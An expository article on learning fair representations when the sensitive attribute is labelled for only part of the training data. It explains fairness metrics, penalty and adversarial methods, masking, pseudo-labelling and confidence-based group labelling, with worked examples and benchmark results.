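# Learning Fair Representations When the Sensitive Attribute Is Known for Only Part of the Training Data

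## The problem: fairness training with most attribute labels missing

Fair representation learning trains a model to encode data about people so that a sensitive attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, is hard to recover from the encoding. Decisions based on this encoding should then treat the groups alike, even if someone else makes them later for a purpose the encoder's designer did not anticipate. Nearly all the standard methods require the sensitive attribute for every training example. In practice, an organisation may have it for only a few per cent of examples, though it has the other features for all of them.

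### What a representation gives away

An encoder is the part of a model that turns an input, such as a loan applicant's row in a table or a photograph of a face, into a vector of numbers called a representation. A classifier, often a single linear layer, maps the vector to a decision. Plain training adjusts both parts to predict the task label Y, such as income, as accurately as possible. It doesn't penalize representations that reveal the sensitive attribute A, so if A correlates with anything useful for predicting Y, traces of A end up in the vector.

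Deleting the column that records A does little about this, because other columns serve as proxies for it. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, give the example of redlining, in which lenders used an applicant's neighbourhood as a proxy for race or class. In Adult, a table of US census records that much of this literature uses, the column "relationship" contains the values "husband" and "wife", which predict sex almost perfectly. The experiments in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) leave that column out for this reason. According to *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020), deleting the gender column from Adult and retraining barely changes either the accuracy or the ratio between the groups' rates of positive predictions. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness*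 (2023) reports that also deleting the features most correlated with the sensitive attributes made those attributes harder to predict, but still possible, and lowered accuracy.

*An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) reports the same problem outside census data, in four public-policy settings. Omitting the protected attribute narrowed the disparities somewhat in education crowdfunding and in predicting student outcomes, but did not remove them. It had no effect on disparities in housing safety, and it made the models slightly less fair on average in a mental health programme for inmates.

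With images there is no column to delete. The usual test is a probe, a classifier trained on the finished representations to see how much of A it can recover. Its score is balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy in each group, so guessing between two groups scores 50%. In *FairSplit*, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) trained networks for ordinary tasks, such as recognising a smile, on features from the image model CLIP. A linear probe recovered gender from the embeddings with 98 to 99% balanced accuracy. For a plainly trained network on Adult, a linear probe scored 72% and a small neural network probe scored 79%.

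Medical imaging models also encode sensitive attributes. In *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026), a simple classifier predicted sex from the embeddings of five models with 68 to 95% accuracy, though nobody had trained those models to predict it. Askari and Golnari (2026) point out in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* that chest X-ray models encode even self-reported race, which clinicians cannot read from the image.

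### Three ways to measure a gap

Suppose a bank's model accepts or rejects 200 applicants, 100 from each of two groups, and Y = 1 means the applicant would repay.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, accepted | 48 | 18 |
| Would repay, rejected | 12 | 12 |
| Would default, accepted | 8 | 7 |
| Would default, rejected | 32 | 63 |

The demographic parity gap is the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions. The model accepts 56 of 100 people in group 0 and 25 of 100 in group 1, so the gap is 31 percentage points.

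The equal opportunity gap is the difference in true positive rates, which here means acceptance rates among people who would repay. These are 80% (48 of 60) and 60% (18 of 30), so the gap is 20 points. The equalized odds gap also includes the difference in false positive rates, which are 20% (8 of 40) and 10% (7 of 70), a difference of 10 points. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) adds the two differences, which gives 30 points. Other papers use the larger difference or the average, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

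These measures can give very different results for the same model. A perfect model of the same 200 people would accept 60 from group 0 and 30 from group 1. Its equal opportunity and equalized odds gaps would be zero, but its demographic parity gap would be 30 points because the groups' base rates differ. Zhao and Gordon showed in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) that, for any classifier, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the base-rate gap minus the demographic parity gap. If the bank accepted both groups at equal rates, its two error rates would therefore add up to at least 30 points.

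### Why a fair representation protects later uses

Madras and colleagues describe a data owner who sells representations to a vendor, who then trains a classifier the owner never sees. The vendor may be indifferent to fairness or may want to discriminate. An owner who can only check particular classifiers has no defence against such a vendor. It would help if the representation itself had a property that limits how unfair any classifier trained on it can be.

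Total variation distance supplies one. Write Z for the representation. Take any rule that answers yes or no on seeing Z, and compare how often it answers yes in the two groups. The total variation distance d is the largest difference that any rule can produce:

d = max over rules g of | P(g(Z) = 1 | A = 0) − P(g(Z) = 1 | A = 1) |

A vendor's classifier is such a rule, and the quantity inside the bars is its demographic parity gap. So no classifier built on Z can have a gap above d, whatever its task. *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (2025) defines a fair representation as one independent of A, which is the case d = 0.

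The same number governs how well a discriminator, a classifier that guesses A from Z, can do. Its balanced accuracy is

½ P(h = 0 | A = 0) + ½ P(h = 1 | A = 1) = ½ + ½ ( P(h = 1 | A = 1) − P(h = 1 | A = 0) )

and the last bracket is at most d, so the best discriminator scores (1 + d)/2. McNamara and colleagues proved the equivalent statement in terms of error rates, and also that the bound is tight: a vendor who simply uses the best discriminator's guess as the decision reaches it.

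Suppose the encoder outputs one of three codes, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in group 0 and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in group 1. The most unequal rule accepts only the first code, so it accepts 50% of group 0 and 20% of group 1, which gives d = 0.3. The best discriminator predicts group 0 for the first code and group 1 for the third. Its accuracy is 65% whichever group it predicts for the second.

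For the CLIP embeddings above, the probe's 98% accuracy means that d is at least 0.96, so a hostile vendor could produce a gap of 96 points. An indifferent vendor may produce a much smaller one. When Shkabrii and colleagues trained a plain classifier on such an embedding to predict whether a person is young, the gap between women and men was 21 points. Encoding A makes a large gap possible, but how much of that information a classifier uses depends on the task. Removing the traces of A can still help. After Askari and Golnari erased the linearly readable traces of sex, race and age from X-ray embeddings, age groups differed less in how often a classifier called sick patients healthy.

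Measuring d is hard because a better probe might exist, so any particular probe gives only a lower bound. Shkabrii and colleagues trained part of an embedding to be independent of gender. On a task about wavy hair, a linear probe for gender then scored 64%, which suggests d is about 0.29, but a small neural network scored 95%, which puts d at 0.90 or more. Similarly, in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), a nearest-neighbour probe predicted race at close to chance for almost all the models, but a neural network could still classify it. McNamara and colleagues add that anyone who wants a representation to look fair has a reason to choose a weak probe.

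Sample size matters too. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, warn that overfitting can make estimates of such bounds from the training data too low. Their method fits the discriminator on one part of the data, measures its gap on another, and returns no encoder if the upper end of the confidence interval exceeds a limit set by the user. Both steps use separate examples with a known A. In the analysis of *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020), the bound on the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples from each group. If A is available for one example in a hundred, that bound is ten times as wide as with full labels.

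The protection for unforeseen tasks is also specific to demographic parity. Equalized odds compares the groups' representations separately among people with Y = 1 and people with Y = 0, so its guarantee holds only for the Y used in training. In practice, some of the benefit seems to carry over to other tasks. Madras and colleagues trained an encoder on insurance records of more than 60,000 patients, using age above or below 70 as the sensitive attribute and targeting equalized odds on a mortality-risk index. They then froze the encoder and trained ordinary classifiers on its output for ten medical conditions it had never seen. Their representation gave the smallest equalized odds gap on seven of the ten, and on average the gap was about 20% below that of a model trained on the raw data.

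### Two ways to reduce the distance, and where they need A

When every training example has a sensitive-attribute label, most methods add a fairness term to the training loss. Luo and colleagues list many variants, but two families matter most for what follows.

A statistical penalty computes a measure of dependence between Z and A on each batch of training data and adds it to the loss. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) maps each representation through a feature function φ and compares the groups' averages:

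MMD² = ‖ average of φ(zᵢ) over examples with A = 0 − average of φ(zᵢ) over examples with A = 1 ‖²

A enters in deciding which average an example belongs to. An example with no recorded A belongs to neither.

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) works on pairs of examples instead:

HSIC = (n − 1)⁻² · trace( K_Z H K_A H )

Here n is the number of examples in the batch, K_Z contains the similarity between each pair of representations, K_A contains the similarity between each pair of attribute values, and H is a fixed matrix that subtracts averages. With a Gaussian kernel as the similarity measure, HSIC is zero only if Z and A are independent. Computing an entry of K_A requires both examples' attributes, so when 10% of the examples are labeled, only about 1% of the entries are available. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, Shkabrii and colleagues found that an HSIC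 penalty on the whole embedding cut the demographic parity gap from 52.8 to 26.6 points, while average precision, their measure of task performance, fell from 84.5 to 80.7.

Adversarial debiasing replaces the formula with a second network. A discriminator h tries to predict A from Z, and the encoder f learns to defeat it. In the version of Madras and colleagues, the encoder, a task classifier g and an optional decoder k, which reconstructs the input, minimise

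α · L_task( g(Z), Y ) + β · L_rec( k(Z, A), X ) + γ · L_adv( h(Z), A )

while the discriminator maximises the last term. Training alternates: the encoder's side takes a step with h fixed, then h takes a step with the others fixed. For demographic parity the adversarial term is

L_adv = 1 − (average of |h(z) − A| over group 0) − (average of |h(z) − A| over group 1)

and its value for the best possible h is d itself. That is why Madras and colleagues insist on a strong discriminator; a weak one underestimates d, and the encoder stops too early. A is the discriminator's target, it decides which average an example counts in, and the decoder takes it as an input as well.

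In both families, the task loss requires Y but not A. The fairness term always requires A, and it also requires Y for equalized odds and equal opportunity, though not for demographic parity. Madras and colleagues can also set α to zero and learn the encoder without a task classifier, which worked better in their transfer experiments.

### The partial setting

Now suppose A is missing for most of the data. In the most common variant, every example has its task label and some also have A. Jung, Chun and Moon, in *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels*, divide the training data into an attribute-labelled set of records (x, a, y) and an attribute-unlabelled set of records (x, y), and want a classifier that is unbiased with respect to A for everyone. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-FairVAE*, use the same division but want a representation from which A is as hard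 as possible to infer. The label ratio is the share of examples in the attribute-labelled set. At a ratio of 1%, a batch of 128 images contains one or two examples that the fairness term can use, and often none from one of the groups.

In a second variant, the training data has no task labels, and only a few inputs come with A. A data owner faces this when they must release an encoder before anyone has decided what to predict with it. The fairness term for demographic parity still applies, but without Y, training needs another objective, such as reconstructing the input, to keep the representation useful.

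In the remaining variant, Y and A are in two separate datasets, and no example has both. McNamara and colleagues describe a credit bureau that prepares the data and a bank that holds the repayment records. The bureau learns the encoder from X and A without seeing Y. One can measure a classifier's demographic parity gap by running it on the dataset with A. Without further assumptions, one cannot measure the equal opportunity gap, because that requires examples with both Y and A.

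Values of A are missing for several reasons. Image files don't include A, and annotating it costs money. People also decline to answer. According to a figure cited in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), 14% of teenage users of Meta's platforms share their complete profiles, and Wu and colleagues note that most YouTube users do not state their gender. Privacy law, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, also restricts the collection of some attributes.

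### The mirror case: missing task labels

Earlier work on "fair semi-supervised learning" mostly solved a different problem, in which A is complete and task labels are missing. In *Fairness Constraints in Semi-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), for instance, every training example has x and A, but only some have Y. The method links every pair of examples with a weight that grows as the two get closer, and spreads the known task labels along these links to the examples without one. It minimises a classification loss plus a loss for this spreading, while keeping the covariance between A and the classifier's score under a threshold. The algorithm alternates between fitting the classifier with the guessed task labels fixed and updating the guesses with the classifier fixed.

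The demographic parity constraint of Zhang and colleagues does not contain Y, so examples without task labels add data to the fairness term without any need to guess those labels. Their constraints on error rates do contain Y and therefore depend on guessed labels. Missing A is a worse problem because every version of the fairness term requires it, including the one for demographic parity, so the additional data helps only the task loss. Wu and colleagues start from a gap in the earlier literature, where the semi-supervised methods they review assume that the sensitive attribute is available for every sample.

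### The benchmarks

Four datasets recur in the experiments. Adult has about 45,000 records from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The sensitive attribute is usually sex. COMPAS, released by the news organisation ProPublica, describes criminal defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. The sensitive attribute is usually ethnicity, though some papers use sex and age. CelebA has about 203,000 photographs of celebrities with labels such as "smiling" or "attractive", and the sensitive attribute is gender. UTKFace has about 24,000 face images labelled with age and ethnicity. Models typically predict the age group, with ethnicity as the sensitive attribute.

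Shkabrii and colleagues measured the gaps that plain training leaves on all four, in percentage points, with the equalized odds gap as the sum of the two differences:

| Dataset | Task | Attribute | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income | Gender | 19.4 | 9.3 | 18.2 |
| COMPAS | Reoffending | Gender and age, four groups | 35.2 | 24.9 | 55.4 |
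| CelebA | "Attractive" | Gender | 52.8 | 36.8 | 75.0 |
| UTKFace | Age, three classes | Race, three groups | 27.9 | 29.1 | 35.9 |

On Adult, the model's demographic parity gap is almost exactly the difference in base rates between men and women, 19.8 points. On CelebA, the base rates differ by 40 points and the model's gap is nearly 53, so plain training widens a difference already in the labels.

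These datasets all come with attribute labels, so experimenters simulate the shortage by hiding A for a chosen share of the training examples, usually at random. They keep A in the test set so that they can measure the gaps. Jung and colleagues, for instance, reduce the share of training examples with labels from 100% to 10%. This allows a direct comparison with fully supervised fair learning on the same data. However, hiding labels at random assumes that people whose attribute is missing resemble the rest, and people who decline to answer may differ.

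Researchers disagree about what to do with the examples whose A is missing. The simplest approach is to use them for the task and leave them out of the fairness term. Many methods instead train an attribute classifier on the labelled examples and treat its predictions, or pseudo-labels, as if they were observed values. Because those predictions are sometimes wrong, other methods carry the classifier's uncertainty into the fairness term. A fourth group includes the missing attribute in the representation model, which learns from labelled and unlabelled examples together. A fifth group does not infer the attribute at all and pursues fairness by means that do not require it.

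## Using attribute labels only where they exist

The simplest approach keeps the attribute-unlabelled examples in the task loss and "masks" them out of the fairness term. With n training examples, of which m have a recorded A, the model minimises

(average task loss over all n examples) + λ · (fairness term over the m attribute-labelled examples)

where λ sets the weight of fairness. Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*, write the loss in this general form, which accepts any of the penalties above.

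### The case for guessing nothing

If labels are missing at random, and not because certain people withhold them, the labelled people in each group are a random sample of that group. The model's average prediction for them is an unbiased estimate of its average for the whole group, and the difference between the two groups' estimates is an unbiased estimate of the gap. This estimate can also be fairly precise. For example, 40,000 records with a 5% label ratio and a 20% minority include 1,600 labelled people from the majority and 400 from the minority. If the model accepts 30% of the majority and 20% of the minority, the estimated gap of 10 points has a standard error of 2.3 points.

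Masking also needs no second model, so no classification errors enter the fairness term. The organisation never assigns an ethnicity to someone who declined to state one.

A small set of examples with attribute labels can be enough to affect fairness gaps. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, trained a network on the Adult dataset to predict income while a discriminator tried to recover gender from its hidden layer. The discriminator used a separate stream of examples with known gender. In most of their settings, 500 such examples, or 1.5% of the training data, had a significant effect on the gaps.

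When the stream had equal numbers of men and women, the gaps shrank more and varied less between runs than with the dataset's ratio of two to one, but accuracy also fell further. A stream of only high earners reduced the equal opportunity gap the most, because the discriminator then compared men and women only within that class.

### Why not discard the unlabelled examples

A cruder method also drops examples without attribute labels from the task loss, which wastes their task labels. *BARACK* (Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) analyses a method that minimises the loss of the worst-off group using only the m examples with attribute labels. Its bound on the excess loss scales as 1/√(qm), where q is the share of the rarest group. If only 5% of the examples have attribute labels, such a bound is about 4.5 times as large as it would be if all of them did.

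Jung and colleagues compared two ways of handling missing attribute labels on UTKFace, using an MMD-based penalty. When only 10% of the images had labels for A, discarding the rest gave about 74% accuracy. Keeping the rest and giving them random attribute labels, which the paper treats as equivalent to masking, gave 82%. The largest accuracy gap between ethnic groups within an age class was 36 points when the unlabelled images were discarded and 37 when they were kept, compared with 24 when all images had labels.

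On CelebA, however, discarding the images without attribute labels worked better than giving them random labels. At the same label ratio, discarding left a gap of 5.8 points in recognising blond hair, compared with 26.7 for random labels, and was slightly more accurate. Ten per cent of CelebA is well over 10,000 images, which may be plenty for learning hair colour. Random labels are also an imperfect stand-in for masking, because they mix people from both groups into each group's average and so make a penalty such as MMD underestimate the gap. A masked penalty does not have this problem, so the CelebA result is weaker evidence against masking than it looks.

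### What happens in a small batch

In a batch of 128 examples with a 5% label ratio and a 20% minority, each example has a 1% chance of being both labelled and from the minority, so the batch contains about 1.3 such examples on average. The probability of having none is 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%, and the probability of having exactly one is about 36%.

With no labelled minority example, MMD is undefined because one of its two averages has no members, so the program has to skip the fairness step. HSIC is exactly zero, as it would be for a perfectly fair representation. In both cases the penalty contributes no gradient. With one labelled minority example, the group average is that person's representation. The gradient then pulls this person and the majority towards each other in every way they differ, and most of those differences may have nothing to do with A.

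Many penalties square the estimated gap, which biases them upward. Suppose the model's average score is 0.5 in the majority and 0.4 in the minority, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each group. The true squared gap is 0.01. An estimate of the gap from five majority examples and one minority example has a variance of 0.09/5 + 0.09 = 0.108, so its expected square is 0.118, almost twelve times the true value. Training can reduce this excess by giving everyone similar scores, which lowers accuracy without necessarily closing the gap. *Metrizing Fairness* (2022) proves more generally that the empirical unfairness penalty is a biased estimate of the true one.

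The same difficulty appears even when every example has an attribute label, if batches are tiny. *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021) reports that three earlier methods could not beat a naive baseline on Adult at a batch size of one. The paper's own method, which has a convergence guarantee for small batches, did almost as well with four examples per batch as with the full dataset.

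A discriminator's usual loss is a sum over individual examples, so small batches make it noisy but not biased. A batch without minority examples pushes the discriminator towards always predicting "majority", but later batches correct this. However, the discriminator trains repeatedly on the same few labelled people and may memorise them. The encoder then learns to hide A for those people, while a newly trained probe could still recover it for everyone else. Wu and colleagues say representations may stay unfair partly because it is hard to train a strong discriminator on scarce labels.

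### Stratified batches and running averages

One remedy is to draw labelled examples separately, as Beutel and colleagues did, and to fix how many come from each group. According to *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025), batches with equal numbers from the two groups give unbiased gradients of the gap measure before it is squared. Squaring the gap still biases the gradient unless one batch is used to estimate the gap and an independent batch to estimate its gradient.

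Stratified training reuses the labelled examples heavily. A dataset of 20,000 with the proportions above has 200 labelled people from the minority. If every batch of 128 comes with 16 of them, each appears about 12 times in one pass through the data.

Another remedy is to carry group averages over from earlier batches. If each new batch gets a weight of 1%, the running average reflects roughly the last 100 batches, which in the example contain about 130 labelled minority examples, compared with one or two in a single batch. The older values come from earlier versions of the encoder, so they are slightly out of date. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) applies a related idea when a model makes predictions in small batches. Its algorithm lets individual batches exceed the fairness limit and adjusts a penalty as it goes so that the limit holds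 in aggregate.

Neither remedy adds information about A, so a large network can still overfit the fairness term. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) warns that constraints on the labelled subset alone may perform poorly, particularly on complicated problems. Ţifrea and colleagues observed such overfitting on the Adult dataset when A was known for only a fraction of the training data. Stopping training early prevented the overfitting but could leave the model undertrained on predicting income. The masked penalty then did little or no better than a naive baseline that gave a random share of people the favourable outcome regardless of the model's prediction.

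### Training fewer parameters on the labelled examples

Ţifrea and colleagues avoid this trade-off by handling prediction and fairness in separate steps. They first train an ordinary model on all the data, then freeze it and add a small correction T(x), such as a linear function, to its output. The correction minimises the fairness penalty on the labelled examples plus a term that keeps the new predictions close to the old ones. That term requires neither Y nor A, so it can use every example. In the test on Adult with scarce labels, both approaches reached similarly small gaps in false positive rates, but only the separate correction kept the prediction error low.

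Retraining only the last layer follows the same logic. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) describes this as more data-efficient because the last layer usually has several orders of magnitude fewer parameters than the whole network. In *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023), Mao, Deng and colleagues train a network normally, freeze the encoder, and fit a new last layer under a fairness constraint. They fit this layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from every combination of A and Y. On CelebA, retraining the last layer gave smaller fairness gaps on test data than training the full network with a constraint, and the gaps grew less between training and test data.

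This works only if the frozen encoder has already learned the features that the task needs. Mao and colleagues tested this on a network trained to recognise blond hair. Its accuracy was 95% on average but only 27% in its worst group. They retrained its last layer on 428 images cropped to the hair alone, 107 from each group. The network then reached 86% accuracy in the worst group on other hair-only images, so the encoder had learned hair colour despite the imbalance.

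Building a balanced set can require many more labels than the set contains. Blond men make up about 1% of CelebA, so finding 107 of them by labelling random images would take nearly 11,000 labels. If the task label, hair colour, is already known, annotating only the blond people would take far fewer.

The larger drawback for fair representation learning is that both methods leave the encoder unchanged, so A remains exactly as recoverable from Z as before, and the bound d on what a later classifier could do does not change. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) reports that retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy on skin-lesion images from 64% to 86%, but questions whether even the retrained classifier had stopped relying on all the unwanted features. A fairer last layer may be enough for an organisation that makes the final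 decisions itself, but one that releases embeddings to others still has to train the encoder.

### FairSplit with labels removed

Shkabrii and colleagues tested a masked fairness term that does train the encoder. Their method, FairSplit, divides the dimensions of an embedding into a Fair Space and a Sensitive Space, and the classifier uses only the Fair Space. One HSIC term reduces the dependence between the Fair Space and A. Another increases the dependence between the Sensitive Space and A, so that information about A can be stored there instead. The algorithm assigns a dimension to the Fair Space if its values vary less within task classes than within sensitive groups. On CelebA with full labels, it assigned 334 of 512 dimensions to the Fair Space.

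For the test, they removed the gender label from a share of the CelebA training images. These images still counted in the loss for predicting the label "attractive", but not in any loss term that involves gender. In separate runs, they kept every label but flipped some at random. The table gives averages over five runs. Performance is average precision, which measures how well the model ranks positive examples above negative ones. The last column, calculated from the gaps, shows how much of FairSplit's full-label improvement over plain training remained.

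| Gender labels in training | Demographic parity gap | Average precision | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 52.8 | 84.5 | – |
| All correct | 18.3 | 80.4 | 100% |
| 10% removed | 21.8 | 81.0 | 90% |
| 30% removed | 28.0 | 81.4 | 72% |
| 50% removed | 36.7 | 83.3 | 47% |
| 70% removed | 46.5 | 84.4 | 18% |
| 10% flipped | 28.3 | 82.8 | 71% |
| 30% flipped | 53.1 | 85.5 | none |

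The improvement shrinks roughly in proportion to the share of labels until half are removed, then faster. The lowest share tested is 30%, far above the few per cent that many organisations have. Even at 30%, a batch of 128 contains about 38 labelled images, roughly 22 of women and 16 of men, so batches missing one group cannot explain the decline.

Wrong labels did more damage than missing ones. Flipping 10% of the labels reduced the improvement about as much as removing 30%, and flipping 30% eliminated it. A flipped label puts an example in the wrong group instead of just leaving it out of the comparison.

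This favours masking over guessing only when the guesses are poor. Suppose 70% of the labels are missing and an attribute classifier fills them in with a 10% error rate, so that 7% of all labels are wrong. If those errors acted like random flips, the gap would probably be below 28.3, judging by the table, compared with 46.5 with masking.

Results probably worsen after labels are removed partly because the hyperparameters no longer suit the data. Shkabrii and colleagues kept theirs unchanged in this test, whereas Jung and colleagues searched for new ones at every label ratio. Removing labels can weaken the penalty as well as make it noisier. FairSplit's loss for compressing each group in the Sensitive Space is a sum over labelled examples, so removing 70% of the labels reduces it to about 30% of its original size, while the task loss stays the same. HSIC would fall to about 9% if the program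 still divided by the full batch size, but would keep its scale if the program divided by the number of labelled examples.

Removing labels appears to have the same effect as weakening the penalty, since the gap and the average precision both move back towards their values under plain training. With half the labels removed, FairSplit's gap of 36.7 and average precision of 83.3 are close to those of FairMixup, another method in the same paper, with full labels (37.2 and 83.1). In the main comparison, Shkabrii and colleagues accepted any setting that kept at least 95% of plain training's average precision on validation data, which is about 80.3 here. The runs with missing labels could therefore have lost more average precision and still been accepted. In a separate test with full labels, a higher weight on the Fair Space's HSIC term reduced the gap sharply while average precision fell gradually.

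The training schedule may also have contributed. The fairness terms were active for only 100 steps, so with 70% of the attribute labels removed, they used fewer than 4,000 labelled images out of the tens of thousands available. A higher weight on these terms, longer training or a separate stream of labelled images might recover some of the lost improvement, but the experiment did not include these changes.

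## Predicting the missing attribute labels

A masked fairness term leaves out everyone whose sensitive attribute A is missing, even when their other features make its value obvious. Pseudo-labelling uses an attribute classifier to predict A from those features, and training then treats the predictions as observed values.

The main advantage of predicting the missing labels is that it completes the dataset, so any existing fairness method can be used without modification. Pseudo-labels also solve the problem of having too few labelled minority examples in each batch. In the earlier example, a batch of 128 contained about 1.3 such examples. It contains about 26 when predicted labels are included.

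Supporters add that a moderately accurate attribute classifier may be enough. Suppose it misclassifies 10% of people in each of two equally large groups, and its errors are unrelated to the main model's decisions. Each predicted group then consists of 90% true members and 10% members of the other group, so the measured gap is 80% of the true one, and a penalty that eliminates the measured gap also eliminates the true one.

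Accuracy around this level is realistic for photographs. On UTKFace, with four ethnic groups, Jung and colleagues' attribute classifier labeled 88% of images correctly when trained on 80% of the labels, and 78% when trained on only 10%, about 2,000 images.

Clustering can replace a classifier for predicting missing attribute labels. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) groups similar examples and gives every unlabelled example in a cluster the most common attribute among the cluster's labelled members. The paper uses these labels to compress a training set into a few synthetic images per class. When only 10% or 5% of examples had attribute labels, the compressed sets were less fair than with full labels but clearly fairer than those from ordinary compression.

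### Adding confident predictions in rounds

Self-training tries to improve the attribute classifier itself with the unlabelled examples. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, describe the standard loop. A classifier trains on the labelled examples and predicts labels for the others. Predictions above a confidence threshold join the training set, and a new classifier trains on the enlarged set, minimising

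(average loss on labelled examples) + γ · (average loss on pseudo-labelled examples)

plus a regularisation term, where γ sets the influence of the predictions. The loop ends when no examples remain or none of the remaining predictions passes the threshold. If every prediction joined in the first round, the new classifier would perform no better than the old one.

The procedure assumes that most errors lie near the classifier's decision boundary, where its confidence is low. A low confidence threshold lets in more errors, but a very high one relies heavily on confidence scores that may be biased when labels are scarce. The best threshold may also change from round to round. Some methods therefore accept a fixed proportion of the most confident predictions and increase it each round. Others choose the threshold that minimises an upper bound on the error rate among the accepted examples.

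Once a wrong prediction passes the threshold, it becomes training data, and later classifiers tend to repeat the mistake. Amini and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to give the network two output layers. One produces the pseudo-labels and the other trains on them, so errors don't feed directly back into the layer that made them.

Self-training can also start from a classifier that is much less accurate for one group. *Fairness Without Labels* (2025) further trained a gender classifier on the true labels of FairFace, a demographically balanced collection of faces. On a different collection, the classifier's accuracy still differed by 26 points between the two sexes.

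### Confidence-based group labelling

Jung and colleagues published a simpler method in 2022, confidence-based group labelling (CGL). It predicts labels only once and replaces the least certain predictions with random labels. Jung and colleagues give the following steps:

1. Split the attribute-labelled examples into 80% for training and 20% for validation.
2. Train an attribute classifier on the training part.
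3. Choose a confidence threshold τ on the validation part.
4. For each attribute-unlabelled example, keep the predicted attribute if the classifier's confidence is above τ. Otherwise draw the attribute at random from P(A | Y = y), the distribution of A among labelled examples with the same task label.
5. Train the final model on the completed dataset with any fairness method.

If 60% of the labelled photographs of people over 40 show white people, for example, an uncertain photograph of someone over 40 has a 60% chance of getting the label "white", whatever the face looks like.

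To choose τ, CGL treats the threshold as a test of whether a prediction is correct. For each candidate value, it counts the correct predictions above τ and the wrong predictions at or below τ, and it keeps the value with the highest total. Suppose the validation part has 400 examples:

| Confidence | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 247 | 13 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 42 | 28 |
| Up to 0.7 | 25 | 45 |

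With τ = 0, the total is the number of correct predictions, 314. With τ = 0.7 it is 247 + 42 + 45 = 334, and with τ = 0.9 it is 247 + 28 + 45 = 320, so CGL would choose 0.7.

Raising τ past a range of confidence levels therefore helps only if the classifier is wrong on more than half of the examples in that range. This can easily happen with four ethnic groups. With two groups, a well-calibrated classifier is right at least half the time at every confidence level, so the rule would keep all its predictions and CGL would become ordinary pseudo-labelling. The rule can still find uncertain examples with two groups if the classifier is overconfident. Jung and colleagues did not calibrate their classifier, and on UTKFace it assigned a confidence above 0.9 to more than 65% of the images. The chosen threshold separated correct from wrong predictions with 85% accuracy.

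At τ = 0, CGL keeps every prediction, and at τ = 1 it gives everyone without a recorded attribute a random label. These two settings are reversed in the caption and discussion of the paper's threshold study, which contradicts the algorithm. In that study, with 10% of UTKFace labels, an intermediate threshold gave better accuracy and a smaller gap than either extreme, and the threshold set by CGL's rule was close to the best one.

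### Why a random label can be better than the best guess

It may seem odd to discard a prediction that is more likely right than wrong. Jung and colleagues justify this with a proposition about how much a single example contributes to the equal opportunity gap. Among people with task label y, the contribution of an input x is

Δ(x, y) = P(x | A = 1, y) − P(x | A = 0, y)

which is how much more common x is in group 1 than in group 0. By Bayes' rule, this equals

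Δ(x, y) = P(x | y) · [ P(A = 1 | x, y) / P(A = 1 | y) − P(A = 0 | x, y) / P(A = 0 | y) ]

If an ambiguous photograph has P(A = 1 | x, y) = 0.55 and the two groups are equally large, the bracket is 0.55/0.5 − 0.45/0.5 = 0.2. A hard pseudo-label changes 0.55 to 1 and 0.45 to 0, which makes the bracket 2, an error of 1.8. A random label changes both probabilities to 0.5, which makes the bracket 0, an error of only 0.2.

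For a clear photograph, the hard label is instead closer to the true value than the random label. At a probability of 0.95, the true value is 1.8, so the hard label is off by 0.2 and the random label by 1.8. The two are equally far off at a probability of 0.75.

Under the proposition, a random label is closer to the truth whenever the probability of the predicted group is below (1 + that group's share of the people with task label y) / 2. If one of two groups makes up 20% of these people, the limit is 0.6 when the smaller group is predicted and 0.9 when the larger one is, but CGL applies a single threshold to both.

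The proposition supports random labels for uncertain examples, but it does not justify the way CGL chooses its threshold. It assumes an ideal attribute classifier and two groups, and in that case CGL's rule would keep every prediction, including the one at 0.55. The proposition also concerns one example at a time. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that a better estimate for each example is not quite the same as a better estimate of the whole gap, since errors from different examples can cancel out. A soft label of 0.55 would reproduce the contribution of 0.2 exactly, and methods that carry uncertainty into training make use of this.

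Their second proposition shows that an example x contributes nothing to the fairness gap if its attribute is drawn at random from P(A | Y = y), whatever the model predicts for x. Each fraction in the bracket is then a number divided by itself, so the bracket is 1 − 1 = 0, and the constraint acts only on the other examples. Consistent with this, FairSplit performed like plain training when Shkabrii and colleagues randomly shuffled all the gender labels in CelebA.

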